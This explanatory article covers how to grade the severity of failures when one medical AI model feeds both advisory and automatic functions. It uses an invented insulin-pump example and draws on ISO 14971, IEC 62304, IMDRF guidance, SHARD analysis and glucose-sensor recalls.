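# Severity classification when one medical AI model feeds both advisory and automatic functions

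## One model, several functions: the background

In severity classification, safety analysts ask what harm could follow if part of a system failed, grade the worst credible harm on a fixed scale, and use the grade to decide how carefully to build and check that part. Medical AI complicates this because one trained model can supply the same number to a person as advice and to a machine that acts on it automatically.

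In an invented example, a device treats people with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Every five minutes, a model turns the signal from a sensor under the skin into a glucose estimate. Three functions use the estimate. A phone displays it and sounds an alert when it is too high or too low. At mealtimes, the phone also suggests a dose of insulin, which the patient must confirm before a pump delivers it. Between meals, day and night, the pump raises or lowers its background flow of insulin automatically.

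Too much insulin lowers blood glucose until the brain runs short of fuel. The patient becomes shaky and confused, and may then have a seizure, lose consciousness or die. Too little insulin lets glucose rise, which usually does harm more slowly, although a person with type 1 diabetes who gets no insulin can be in danger within a day.

Suppose the model's estimate is too high. The display then shows a wrong number, which harms the patient only if they act on it. The dosing function suggests a wrong dose, which the patient may or may not confirm. The pump automatically delivers the wrong amount of insulin. How dangerous the model is therefore depends on which function uses its output.

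Regulators reason similarly. *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), ties the possible harms of software to its specific intended use and recommends assessing each function separately when a device has several. One of its examples is software that relieves pain through a therapeutic experience, with much the same therapy given to two groups of patients. Cancer patients use it alongside prescribed painkillers, which they still have if the software fails. Arthritis patients who cannot take other pain medication would lose their whole treatment, so the forum considers that the risk could be higher for them.

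### The vocabulary of failure and harm

The model is only the trained component, here the software that turns a sensor signal into a glucose value. A function is one use of that value, such as the pump's automatic adjustment. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Multiple Function Device Products* similarly defines a function as "a distinct purpose of the product", which may be all or part of the product's intended use. A failure mode is a specific way a function can go wrong. For example, the pump might act on a value that is too high or arrives ten minutes late, or it might receive no value at all.

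*Medical devices* (2019), the international risk-management standard known as ISO 14971, defines the standard terms for what happens next. A hazard is a potential source of harm, in this case insulin that the patient does not need. A hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes people to the hazard, such as the pump delivering the surplus insulin to a sleeping patient. Harm is injury or damage to health, such as a seizure (the standard also counts damage to property and the environment). Severity measures how bad the possible consequences are, so a seizure that needs an ambulance ranks above an hour of shakiness. Risk combines the severity of a harm with the probability that it occurs.

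The word "hazard" is hard to apply when the thing that fails is information. *Hazard and hazardous situation*, an article by the medical-device regulation consultancy Johner Institute, points out that a wrong display injures nobody directly but is a link in a chain of causes. The article offers two narrower definitions, both compatible with ISO's. Under the first, the hazard is the last link before the hazardous situation, in this case the surplus insulin. Under the second, it is any outward behaviour of the device that contributes to harm, which includes showing the wrong number on the screen. IMDRF is closer to the second definition, since it refers to information-related hazards such as delayed or erroneous data. The first is more convenient for a shared model because the wrong estimate at the start and the surplus insulin at the end are then the same for all three functions, so analysts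 can concentrate on the path between them.

One harm can also lead to another. For example, low glucose causes confusion, the confusion causes a fall, and the fall breaks a hip. Each of these is a harm in ISO's sense and has its own probability. According to the Johner Institute, most manufacturers do not examine the sequence in this detail and so estimate their risks wrongly. *Medical Devices* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2023), the Indian edition of ISO's guidance on applying its standard, gives a worked example with an electrical wire. The insulation cracks (probability 0.01) and falls off (0.10), and the user connects and switches on the device (0.10) and then removes the cover (0.10). Multiplying the four gives a probability of 1 in 100,000 that the user is exposed to live voltage. From there, the probability of discomfort is 0.10, of a burn 0.01 and of death 0.001. The same hazardous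 situation can therefore lead to three harms, with overall probabilities ranging from one in a million for discomfort to one in 100 million for death.

Software rarely allows that calculation. A worn wire is a random fault with a measurable rate. A mistake in code or in training is a systematic fault, which causes a failure only when a particular combination of inputs occurs, but does so every time. The Bureau of Indian Standards text reports no consensus on how to quantify such faults, and it recommends judging the risk on severity alone where nobody can estimate the probability of harm. IMDRF suggests assuming that the software fails, by setting the probability of failure to 1, and estimating only what follows. Testers can count a trained model's errors on recorded patient data, but the count applies only to patients and sensors like those in the test. Severity therefore matters more in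 judging the risk of the glucose model than that of the wire.

### From advice to automatic action

The three functions differ in how directly the model's output affects the patient. The display is advisory, so the patient reads a number and decides whether to eat, inject or do nothing.

The software goes further with the mealtime dose, calculating a complete treatment and carrying it out once the patient approves it with a tap on the screen. IMDRF has no separate grade for action after approval. It classes any output that a user weighs before anything happens as "non-autonomous", whether that output is a reading or a finished dose, so the dose suggestion is an advisory function like the display. However, the patient has to work out a dose from a reading but can accept a suggested one without any calculation.

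In supervised action, the output needs no approval and takes effect unless a person who is watching steps in. The invented pump would work this way on a hospital ward if a nurse followed the readings and could stop the flow. An identical pump used at home at night, with nobody watching, would be a direct-action function, because no human step comes between output and effect. IMDRF gives a very similar example of software that operates late in the course of care, a glucose monitor whose output automatically controls the dose of basal insulin.

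A mix of advisory and automatic functions is easy to overlook. IMDRF calls software "conditionally autonomous" if it acts alone on some results and brings in a person for others. Its longest worked example is a program that searches health records for signs of prediabetes, a state of raised glucose that often precedes diabetes. Clinicians review every patient who scores above a threshold but none of the others, so when the program wrongly scores a patient low, the decision not to follow up is automatic. The glucose alert has the same weakness. It gives advice when it sounds, but if a falsely high estimate keeps it silent during a real low, a sleeping patient gets no advice to consider.

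More automation does not by itself mean worse harm. A pump that could vary its flow only slightly would do little damage even though it acts alone, while a suggested mealtime dose ten times too large could kill the patient who confirms it. The steps describe who has a chance to intervene, while severity is how bad the harm would be if nobody did. Some standards therefore grade the software's authority separately from severity, in what they call control categories.

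### Two severity scales

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a US military standard usually cited as MIL-STD-882E, contains the best-known severity scale in system safety. It sorts accidents into four categories, and an accident belongs in a category if it could meet any one of that category's criteria. The criteria include environmental damage, which matters little for an insulin pump. The current edition is an amended text, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023).

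| Category (2012 text) | Injury or illness | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | $1 million to just under $10 million |
| Marginal | At least one lost work day | $100,000 to just under $1 million |
| Negligible | No lost work day | Under $100,000 |

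Medical device manufacturers define their own severity scales, and ISO 14971 does not prescribe one. The Bureau of Indian Standards text gives a three-level and a five-level example. The five-level scale is typical, and IMDRF lists nearly the same five terms. The right-hand column below applies the five-level scale to the invented device.

| Level | Result of the harm | Instance from the glucose device |
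|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic or fatal | Death | Fatal low glucose during sleep |
| Critical | Permanent impairment or irreversible injury | Lasting brain injury after a long, severe low |
| Serious or major | Injury or impairment that needs medical or surgical intervention | A seizure that paramedics treat |
| Minor | Temporary injury or impairment that needs no such intervention | An hour of shakiness that fruit juice puts right |
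| Negligible | Inconvenience or temporary discomfort | A false alarm that wakes the patient |

The same event can rank differently on the two scales, so a class name means little without the table that defines it. If one patient has a seizure, spends two nights in hospital and recovers fully, the event is "serious" on the medical manufacturer's scale, the middle of five levels. On the military scale it is probably "marginal", the second lowest of four, because "critical" requires permanent disability or at least three people in hospital. Permanent total disability ranks higher on the military scale, where it is "catastrophic", than on the medical one, where it is "critical".

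Some scales also count the number of patients harmed. In a clinical safety report under the British NHS's *Core Information Standard*, the death of one patient is "major" and only the death of several is "catastrophic". A severe injury with recovery expected in the short term is "considerable" for one patient and "major" for several. A mechanical defect may affect one pump, but a flaw in the glucose model is present in every pump that runs that version, so such a scale can rate the flaw one level higher than a worn part that causes the same injury.

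Ranking harms also involves value judgments, even with a severity table. The Johner Institute asks whether a permanently stiff knee is worse than a brief threat to life that an intensive-care physician resolves without lasting damage. With the glucose device, one bad estimate might put the patient in hospital for a frightening night, followed by full recovery. An estimate that runs slightly low for years would make the pump give slightly too little insulin, and the patient could lose some eyesight. The five-level scale ranks the loss of eyesight as more severe because it is irreversible, although the night in hospital is far more likely to prompt a complaint. To make such gradings reproducible, the institute recommends building each level from yes-or-no features (did the patient die, is the injury reversible, did it require intensive care) and adding examples specific to the device. It also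 warns against labels such as "potentially fatal", which mix probability into severity. The Bureau of Indian Standards text likewise calls for keeping probability out of the definitions.

### What the class decides

The Department of Defense uses "level of rigor" to mean the depth and breadth of analysis and checking that software needs before anyone can rely on it. The severity class and the grade for the software's authority together determine that level. At the highest level, developers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. At the lowest level that still counts as safety work, they need only do safety-specific testing.

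The reasoning comes from the Bureau of Indian Standards text, which presumes that more rigorous design, development and maintenance leave fewer systematic faults in the product. It calls for more rigour where the consequences are more severe and where protection from outside the device is weaker. This presumption is about process and gives no failure rate, but a manufacturer with a limited budget can use it to decide where to spend the money. Equal effort on every function of the glucose device would mean either too much scrutiny of the phone's colour scheme or too little of the insulin pump.

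Much of the later work depends on the class, so it has to be assigned early. IMDRF recommends characterising software risk early in the design phase and assigning the category before any safeguards are in place. The category for an insulin pump that could overdose a patient therefore depends on the harm excess insulin can cause, and a planned alarm does not lower it.

Grading effort in this way has support among people who do the work. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* covers England's safety rules for health software, which date from 2009. The organisation held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers between January and July 2025. Participants wanted the rules to stay mandatory and widely supported a tiered approach with heavier requirements in high-risk areas. All the groups also found critical gaps in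 the existing standards, including in the governance of AI.

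## Tracing one error through each function

To assign a severity class early, analysts have to predict how a device could fail before anyone has built it. Functional failure analysis is a simple way to do this. Analysts list the device's functions, imagine each one failing in a few standard ways, trace each failure to its effect on the patient, and grade the worst harm that could credibly result.

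Pumfrey (1999), in *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*, describes a basic version with three prompts. The analyst asks what happens if a function is missing, operates when nobody needs it, or operates incorrectly. One example is a car's speed sensor, which supplies both the engine's control unit and an automatic gearbox. If the speed data disappear, the engine's control unit loses some of its error checking, which has no significant effect on safety. The same loss is potentially hazardous for the gearbox, because it uses speed to choose gears. The driver would see the speedometer fail, but Pumfrey does not consider that a sufficient warning and calls for a separate one.

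### Guide words and the SHARD method

Pumfrey calls "operates incorrectly" an awkward catch-all. Pumfrey's own method, Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD), uses five more specific prompts, called guide words. It adapts a technique that the chemical company ICI developed in the 1960s, in which engineers study how the flow through each pipe of a plant might deviate from the plan. SHARD applies the technique to flows of information.

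| Guide word | Meaning | Instance from the glucose device |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The information never arrives | The pump receives no glucose estimate |
| Commission | Information arrives when it should not | The phone sends one confirmed dose to the pump twice |
| Early | It arrives too soon | The pump uses an estimate from a new sensor that is still warming up |
| Late | It arrives too late | The pump acts on a ten-minute-old estimate while glucose is falling fast |
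| Value | Its content is wrong | The estimate is far above the true glucose |

The analysis then goes as follows:

1. Understand the design, including unusual conditions such as start-up and maintenance.
2. Choose one flow of information.
3. Describe what it carries, when it occurs and what uses it.
4. Check that the flow is safe when it works as intended.
5. Apply each guide word and write down the specific deviation it suggests.
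6. Look for the causes and effects of that deviation, and for anything in the design that would detect it or limit the damage.
7. If the deviation has a plausible cause and the design does not control its effects well enough, recommend a change. Otherwise, record why it is acceptable.

Severity is an optional column in the resulting table, but a manufacturer that wants to classify functions needs it.

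SHARD works backwards from outputs to inputs. For the glucose device, analysts would start with the insulin leaving the pump, the number and alerts on the phone, and the suggested dose, then turn to the model and the sensor. By then they would have graded the severity of "too much insulin", so they could note that a high glucose estimate leads to it. Pumfrey also recommends analysing data items separately if the receiving end uses them for different purposes, and the same reasoning applies to a single glucose value with three uses.

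*A Framework for Assurance of Medication Safety using Machine Learning* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) applies SHARD to the use of beta-blockers, a type of heart drug, after chest surgery. Patients who took them before the operation need to continue afterwards. Omission can lead to atrial fibrillation, a disturbed heart rhythm that may cause a stroke, while an overdose can lead to low blood pressure. An infusion pump can contribute to either harm by stopping, which causes an omission, or by running at the wrong rate, which causes an underdose or an overdose. An omission may also be the right decision, because a nurse may have good reason to withhold the drug if the patient's blood pressure is already low. The harm from a deviation therefore depends on the patient's condition as well as on the guide word.

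SHARD can find real problems, but there is little evidence about its cost. Pumfrey reports a trial at British Aerospace Airbus in which SHARD revealed a fault that the development team had discovered only during rig testing. The analysis cost less than one twenty-fifth as much as the redevelopment that followed. Pumfrey warns that this one discovery distorts the figures, and that SHARD predicts how a design could behave but does not prove that the finished product is safe.

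### How FMEA differs

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) usually starts from the known ways a component breaks, while SHARD starts from hypothetical deviations. Pumfrey applies FMEA to the same car. When the speed sensor produces no signal, the software calculates the speed as zero, and the gearbox may select too low a gear and lock the wheels. FMEA shows that the gearbox would receive a wrong value, whereas the functional analysis had treated this failure as missing data.

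Many versions of FMEA also produce a score. Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2024), in *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications*, work through a medical imaging process in which an AI tool advises physicians and takes no direct action on the patient. They rate each failure from 1 to 10 for occurrence (O), severity (S) and difficulty of detection (D), and multiply the three:

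Risk priority number = O × S × D

A wrong prediction from an unreliable model scores 3 × 8 × 10 = 240. A faulty prescription scores 2 × 10 × 2 = 40, although its severity is higher. The score is useful for deciding where to add checks, which is how Mercolli and colleagues use it. It cannot replace a severity class, because better detection lowers the score without reducing the harm from an undetected failure.

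### A reading that is too high

Suppose the patient's true glucose is 110 milligrams per decilitre of blood (mg/dL), which is exactly on target, but the model reads 170. One unit of insulin lowers this patient's glucose by 40 mg/dL. The correction dose is:

(reading − target) ÷ 40 = (170 − 110) ÷ 40 = 1.5 units

The patient needs no correction, so 1.5 units lowers their glucose by 60 mg/dL, to 50 mg/dL. This is below 54 mg/dL, the threshold for clinically significant low glucose.

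The result does not depend on where the patient starts. If the true glucose is G, the target is T and the model reads e too high, the dose lowers glucose by G + e − T. That leaves the patient at T − e, the target minus the error. With a target of 110, any overestimate of more than 56 mg/dL therefore takes the patient below 54. (This assumes that the reading is above target, that the figure of 40 is right, and that food and exercise do not intervene.)

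The patient sees 170 on the display. If they do nothing, no harm follows. If they inject 1.5 units by hand, their glucose falls to 50 over the next few hours. They will probably feel shaky and take some sugar, but they could fall asleep first and have a seizure.

The suggested dose is also 1.5 units, and it leads to the same low blood glucose if the patient accepts it. A patient who taps to accept may never ask why they need a correction.

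The pump adds the 1.5 units automatically. Every five minutes it receives another estimate and adjusts the flow to bring the reading to 110. If the error persists, the reading reaches 110 when the true glucose is 50. A single injection wears off, but the pump could keep a sleeping patient at 50 all night, with little margin if exercise earlier in the day lowers their glucose further. The pump would be even more dangerous if its software ignored delivered insulin that had not yet taken effect. It could then add 1.5 units at every reading, or 18 units in an hour.

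Meanwhile, the low-glucose alert does not sound because the model reads 110, so the same error has both caused the low and hidden it. The missing alert is just as dangerous if the low has another cause, such as too much insulin at dinner.

| Function | Failure mode | Effect | Time to harm | Chance to correct | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display | Shows 170 when glucose is 110 | Patient may inject 1.5 units and fall to 50 | A few hours | Finger-prick test before injecting; sugar if symptoms appear | Serious |
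| Suggested dose | Offers 1.5 units too many | Same low after one tap | A few hours | Patient can decline; sugar if symptoms appear | Serious |
| Alert | Silent at 50 because the model reads 110 | Low continues unnoticed | Minutes to hours | Symptoms if awake, almost none if asleep | Catastrophic |
| Pump | Adds insulin until the reading is 110 | Holds true glucose near 50 | Hours, for as long as the error lasts | Symptoms if awake, almost none if asleep | Catastrophic |

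These classes are judgments about an invented device, and a real manufacturer's clinicians would have to defend each one. No class is lowered because someone might correct the error. The pump has a higher severity class than the suggested dose because it can act on the error all night, while the patient confirms only a single dose.

For an advisory function, the wrong output and the wrong treatment are separate events. Jia (2021), in *Embracing Machine Learning in Safety Assurance in Healthcare*, separates them in analysing a model that recommends doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, to doctors treating sepsis. One hazard is that the model recommends a sharp change in dose, and another is that the patient receives it. The doctor decides whether to follow the recommendation. In the glucose device, the patient must tap before a wrong suggestion becomes a wrong dose.

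### A reading that is too low

Suppose the true glucose is still 110 but the model reads 50. The alert sounds, and the patient eats sugar they do not need. They may also skip the insulin for their next meal. If that meal needed six units, their glucose ends up 6 × 40 = 240 mg/dL too high, at 350 instead of 110.

The pump does less damage. It cuts the insulin until the reading climbs back to 110, when the true glucose is 170, and then resumes delivery. One night at 170 does little harm, but a bias in the model could last long enough to harm eyesight because, unlike a sensor fault, it persists after the patient changes sensors.

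For a steady error of this size, the advice can be more dangerous than the automatic adjustment. But Pumfrey stresses that one guide word can suggest several deviations, and "value" also covers a reading that freezes. If the estimate sticks at 50, it never returns to the target, so the pump never resumes insulin, however high the true glucose rises. Without insulin, the patient can develop ketoacidosis, a build-up of acids in the blood that can kill. Analysts who considered only the steady error would miss the pump's most dangerous response to a low reading.

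### No reading at all

When the model produces nothing, the effect depends partly on how the software passes data along. Pumfrey compares a "signal" with a "pool". In a signal, the receiver uses up each value and may have to wait for the next, so the pump would have nothing new to act on. In a pool, the receiver can read the latest value repeatedly. If the last estimate was 170, the pump could keep treating a glucose of 170 long after the model had stopped, and the model's omission would then have become a wrong value at the pump.

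People also notice some omissions more easily than others. The display should update every five minutes, so a blank screen is obvious, and the patient can check their glucose with a finger prick instead. An alert sounds only occasionally, so a night when it fails looks the same as a normal night. SHARD analysts record whether a flow is regular or occasional, partly for reasons like this.

Suppose the pump is designed to stop and sound an alarm when it no longer receives estimates. The patient wakes up and has several hours to inject insulin by hand. Even if they respond slowly, the worst credible result is probably hospital treatment for high glucose. But a patient who relies on the low-glucose alert and sleeps through a severe low could die. For this failure, the advisory function is more dangerous than the automatic one.

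| Function | Failure mode | Effect | Time to harm | Chance to correct | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display and alert | Show 50 when glucose is 110 | Unneeded sugar, skipped mealtime insulin | Hours | Finger-prick test; readings turn high later | Serious |
| Suggested dose | Offers 1.5 units too few | Glucose ends at 170 | Hours | A later dose | Minor |
| Pump | Reads 60 too low for one night | Holds glucose near 170 | Little harm in one night | Finger-prick test | Minor |
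| Pump | Reading frozen at 50 | Insulin stops; possible ketoacidosis | Within a day | Patient may notice an unchanging low or feel ill | Catastrophic |
| Alert | No estimate, so no alert | A severe low passes unnoticed | Minutes to hours | Almost none if asleep | Catastrophic |
| Suggested dose | No estimate, so no suggestion | Patient delays or calculates a dose | Hours | Obvious at once | Minor |
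| Pump | No estimate; stops with an alarm | Glucose rises slowly | Several hours | Patient injects by hand | Serious |
| Pump | No estimate; stops silently | Possible ketoacidosis | Within a day | Symptoms, or the blank display | Catastrophic |

The last two rows show why analysts must specify whether a grade accounts for safeguards. If they follow IMDRF's advice to grade before considering safeguards, the silent stop determines the pump's class.

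### False readings in real use

A recent recall of glucose sensors suggests that people cannot always spot a wrong number, so a model that only gives advice can still cause harm. Abbott (2025) announced on November 24 that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could give falsely low readings. Patients wear these sensors on the body and see the results on a phone or a handheld reader. The company traced the problem to one production line, which had made about 3 million of the sensors in the United States, and estimated that half of those had already expired or been used. The cause was a manufacturing fault, with no suggestion of an error in a trained model, but either kind of error would show the patient a wrong number.

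In FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*, the agency explains how the readings could hurt people. Over an extended period, a patient who believes them may eat too much carbohydrate, or skip or delay insulin, and could be injured or die. The FDA issued an early alert on December 2, 2025, and on February 4, 2026 it classified the action as a Class I recall, the most serious type. (That is a grade for recalls, separate from the severity classes above.)

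According to the FDA, Abbott had reported 736 serious injuries and seven deaths as of November 14, 2025. By January 7, 2026, the number of serious injuries had risen to 860, while the number of deaths remained at seven. Abbott counted 57 of the first 736 injuries in the United States, and none of the deaths occurred there.

These reports do not prove that the sensors caused the harm. The FDA describes the injuries and deaths as "associated with this issue", and Abbott describes them as "potentially associated". People with diabetes sometimes become seriously ill while wearing a sensor that works properly. To establish the cause of a particular injury, investigators would need the sensor's readings, blood measurements from the same period, and a record of what the patient ate and injected.

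Some of the harm may also have come through automatic functions. Abbott's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the fault includes instructions for people whose sensors are connected to automated insulin pumps. An Abbott brochure lists several pump systems that work with its Libre sensors, including Omnipod 5 and t:slim X2. The published totals do not separate people who use these pumps from people who only read the number.

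The recall is still evidence that advice can cause harm. A severity class requires a credible path from the failure to the harm, and in the path the FDA describes, the failure leads to harm only through patients' own decisions. Proof that the failure caused harm in individual cases would matter more for estimating how often the harm occurs.

An earlier recall also shows that severity is graded separately from frequency. FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitoring (CGM) Sensor Recall* concerns three lots of Libre 3 sensors that Abbott recalled in July 2024 because some read falsely high, as in the example of 110 read as 170. FDA knew of only two injuries and no deaths, but it gave the recall its most serious grade and warned that the sensors could lead to severe low glucose, seizures, coma and death.

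### Grading advice as if nobody reviewed it

Manufacturers can collect a model's mistakes in a test and ask a clinician how much harm each would do, without waiting for injury reports. Normand, Borsi and colleagues did this in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) with gpt-oss-120b, a language model OpenAI released in August 2025. The model read patients' coded health records, looked for problems with their medicines, and proposed specific actions, such as stopping a drug.

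In this retrospective study, the researchers selected 300 patients from Cheshire and Merseyside in England, deliberately including complicated and high-risk cases. They excluded 23 because of data problems, leaving 277. An experienced clinician reviewed each patient's record alongside the model's output and judged whether the model had found the right problems and proposed the right action.

The model flagged all 206 patients whom the clinician judged to have a problem, but its full answer was correct for only 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%). The researchers identified 178 failures in 148 patients. Most involved poor judgment about context, and only 14% were factual errors. For example, one patient took two strengths of ramipril, a blood-pressure drug, because no single tablet provides the intended dose of 3.75 mg. The model treated the smaller tablet as a duplicate and recommended stopping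 it.

A clinician then graded the likely harm from each failure, assuming that someone carried out the recommendation without further review. The grades came from a World Health Organization scale that runs from no harm to death. (In her examples for that scale, Jia places a tenfold overdose of insulin in the fatal category.) The results were:

| Likely harm | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| None | 48.3% |
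| Mild | 43.5% |
| Moderate | 7.5% |
| Severe | One failure |
| Death | None |

The potentially severe failure was a recommendation to stop verapamil immediately, even though the patient was taking it to control their heart rate. The percentages do not correspond to whole numbers out of 178, but they fit 147 grades exactly (71, 64, 11 and 1), so the clinician may have given roughly one grade per patient.

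The study assumes no further review, so it effectively treats advice as direct action. In normal use, a doctor would read the recommendation about verapamil and could reject it, whereas software that changed prescriptions automatically would stop the drug. The grades therefore estimate how severe the same model's failures would be in a direct-action function, without putting any patient at risk.

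The severity class should reflect the worst of those failures. About 92% of them would cause no harm or mild harm, but a function that could automatically stop the verapamil belongs in the severe class. Even that class may be too low, because the clinician graded the likely outcome and a severity class reflects the worst credible one.

The absence of deaths is only weakly reassuring. If an event does not occur in n independent trials, the upper 95% limit on its true rate is about 3/n, by a common rule of thumb. For 178 failures that is 1.7%, so as many as one failure in 60 could be fatal even though the study found no deaths. The real uncertainty is greater because the researchers did not choose the patients purely at random and some patients had more than one failure.

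Normand and colleagues also caution that reviews of long-term medicines may offer fewer opportunities for catastrophic mistakes than emergency prescribing. The low share of severe harm may therefore reflect the task more than the model, and it would be a poor guide to how severe errors would be in an insulin pump. The study relied on a single clinician, who could see the model's answers while judging them and so may have agreed with them too readily. The records contained no free-text notes, which might have explained some unusual prescriptions. The model's answers also varied considerably when the researchers ran it repeatedly on the same patient, so another run would probably have produced some different failures.

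The makers of the glucose device could adapt the procedure. They would run the model on recorded sensor data, compare its estimates with blood measurements, and collect the incorrect mealtime doses. A clinician would then grade each error as if the pump had delivered the dose without waiting for the patient to confirm it, recording both the likely outcome and the worst credible one.

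## Where the human check enters the classification

Grading advice as if nobody reviewed it shows how much harm an uncaught error could do, but leaves out the chance that a doctor or patient might catch it. Engineers sometimes account for this check by saying that advisory use lowers severity. That could mean that the harm becomes less likely, that it becomes milder, or only that the software has less control over what happens. Standards for medical devices, weapons, cars and aircraft account for the human check at different points in the classification, so the class of the glucose display depends heavily on which standard its makers follow.

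### ISO 14971: a less likely harm

Under ISO 14971, severity belongs to the harm. A seizure is equally severe whether the patient or the pump delivered the insulin, and a human check can only change how probable it is. Risk managers usually split that probability in two. In *Supporting Risk Management for Medical Devices via the Riskman Ontology and Shapes* (2024), which proposes a formal vocabulary for device risk files, P1 is the probability that a hazardous situation occurs and P2 is the probability that the situation leads to harm. Therefore:

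Probability of harm = P1 × P2

Suppose, with invented figures, that the glucose model reads 170 when the true value is 110. The hazardous situation is that the patient receives insulin they do not need. Of 1,000 patients who see 170 on the display, 600 do nothing, or prick a finger and discover the true value. The other 400 inject insulin, and 1 in 100 of them has a seizure. With the pump, all 1,000 receive the insulin, and 1 in 20 has a seizure because their blood sugar stays low all night.

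| Function | P1, given the error | P2 | Seizures per 1,000 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display | 0.4 | 0.01 | 4 |
| Pump | 1 | 0.05 | 50 |

A finger-prick test lowers P1, the probability of a hazardous situation, because it prevents the injection. Sugar lowers P2, the probability that the situation leads to harm, because the insulin is already in the body by then. A patient who eats sugar in time has an hour of shakiness instead of a seizure. This makes seizures rarer but not less severe, because the risk file lists shakiness and seizures as separate harms.

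The split between P1 and P2 also depends on where analysts place the hazardous situation. If they say it begins when the wrong number appears on the screen, P1 becomes 1 and the finger-prick test moves into P2, which falls to 0.004, so their product stays the same. But if an analyst sets P1 to 1 merely because software is involved and keeps P2 at 0.01, the analysis omits the finger-prick test and the estimate rises from 4 to 10 seizures per 1,000 errors.

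This mistake seems to be common. *An overview of the IEC 62304 standard and software safety classifications*, an article by the training company Medical Device HQ, describes the belief that software makes harm 100% probable as one of the most misunderstood points in the field. People who believe this are thinking of P1, and even P1 can be lower than 100%. In the article's example, software chooses the wrong one of five drugs, and 1% of patients are allergic to drug A. If the faulty software picks at random, 1 patient in 500 receives drug A and is allergic to it (0.2 × 0.01). If it always picks drug A, the figure is 1 in 100. Medical Device HQ suggests assuming the second case for safety, but even then 99% of patients avoid the hazard, although the software has certainly failed.

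Besides catching wrong numbers, a clinician can notice when somebody uses a device outside its intended use. This matters because ISO 14971 ties safety to intended use. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), which compares definitions of safety across industries, points out that an autonomous medical device would have to enforce the limits on its use itself wherever a practitioner could not reasonably do so. For example, if the glucose model works only for adults, a nurse would see that the patient is a child, but an unattended pump would need another way to detect this.

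### What the machine-learning guidance adds

In June, ISO (2026) published the first edition of ISO/TS 24971-2, its guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. The guidance adds no requirements to ISO 14971 and excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI, so it covers the glucose model but not a language model that reviews prescriptions. NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), a review by a certification and consulting organisation, calls that exclusion "conceptually leaky" because language models meet the document's own definition of machine learning.

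The rule that matters most for human checks covers risks whose probability nobody can estimate. Such risks are judged on severity alone, and ISO's final draft, which went to a vote between February and May 2026, extends this rule to machine learning. A check that lowers only the probability then doesn't lower the assessed risk. If the makers of the glucose device don't know how often patients would question a false reading of 170, they cannot use those patients' checks to argue for a lower risk.

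They can try to find out. The final draft suggests usability evaluation, in which people try out the device, as a way to verify that an intervention feature works during human oversight. It also places different kinds of human check at different levels in ISO's order of preference for risk controls:

1. Inherently safe design, such as the choice of model.
2. Protective measures, including alarms and human oversight with a means of intervening.
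3. Information and training, including instructions for monitoring and maintaining users' skills and a plan for handing control back to the user.

On a hospital ward, a stop button that the nurse can reach is a stronger control than a leaflet asking the nurse to be careful. NHS Scotland ranks controls similarly in its clinical safety assessments, classing warnings and training as weak because they rely on users and their competence. It counts existing controls in a hazard's initial risk score only after the project team has verified evidence that they are in place. IMDRF, by contrast, recommends assigning the category before any safeguards are in place, so the same verified check could lower an initial score in Scotland and have no effect on an IMDRF category.

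Some failures, such as the missing low-glucose alert, give the person nothing to check. Under the final draft, manufacturers should include these "silent" failures in the overall residual risk, the risk that remains after all controls. NSF also notes that the published document lists overtrust among its example hazards and has a six-level scale of autonomy, from manual support to full autonomy with continuous learning. But NSF finds that the document rarely explains how to measure the problems it names. It gives no figure for how much a human check reduces risk.

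### IEC 62304: credit for controls outside the software

IEC 62304 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for developing and maintaining medical device software. Manufacturers use it to put software into one of three safety classes, which set the development work required. Johner Institute's *Software Safety Classes (IEC 62304) versus Levels of Concern (FDA)* quotes the definitions in force since 2015. In plain words, they are:

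| Class | Condition, after counting risk controls outside the software |
|---|---|
| A | The software cannot contribute to a hazardous situation, or the resulting risk is acceptable |
| B | The risk is unacceptable, and the possible harm is a non-serious injury |
| C | The risk is unacceptable, and the possible harm is death or serious injury |

A serious injury is one that threatens life, causes permanent impairment, or needs medical treatment to prevent permanent impairment.

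To classify the display, its makers would first assume that the software fails, because IEC 62304 sets the probability of a software failure to 1 for this step. They would then ask whether the failure could contribute to a hazardous situation, which a false reading of 170 clearly could. Next they would consider the controls outside the software, such as a finger-prick test with a separate meter. If the remaining risk is acceptable, the display is in class A. Otherwise it is in class B or C, depending on how severe the harm could be.

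Because of the order of these steps, a small change in the estimated reliability of patients can move the display from class C, the most demanding, straight to class A, the least. A finger-prick test makes a seizure less likely but no less severe. The display therefore drops to class A if patients test often enough to make the risk acceptable, and otherwise stays in class C. It reaches class B only if some control limits the harm itself, for instance by ensuring that the patient's symptoms never go beyond shakiness.

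Manufacturers also set their own criteria for acceptable risk, as ISO 14971 requires. Two companies with identical displays and patients could assign different classes because one tolerates more risk.

The definition does not limit external controls to hardware, so a human check could count if it is outside the software. A finger-prick meter clearly meets that condition. So does the patient who reads a confirmation screen, although the screen itself is part of the software. But if the patient compares the suggested dose only with the reading on the phone, they are checking one output of the model against another, and it would be hard to justify counting that as an external control.

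The assumption that software will fail has caused confusion. IEC's *Amendment 1* (2015) updated the classification "to include a risk-based approach". According to the Johner Institute, the amendment removed a passage that had misled manufacturers, because treating failure as certain throughout the risk analysis makes almost any serious risk look unacceptable. The sentence that sets the probability of failure to 1 remains, but the institute thinks manufacturers tend to overlook that it applies only to choosing the class. For the risk analysis itself, the institute prefers to estimate how likely a software defect is. This is more optimistic than IMDRF's suggestion to assume failure in the risk analysis too.

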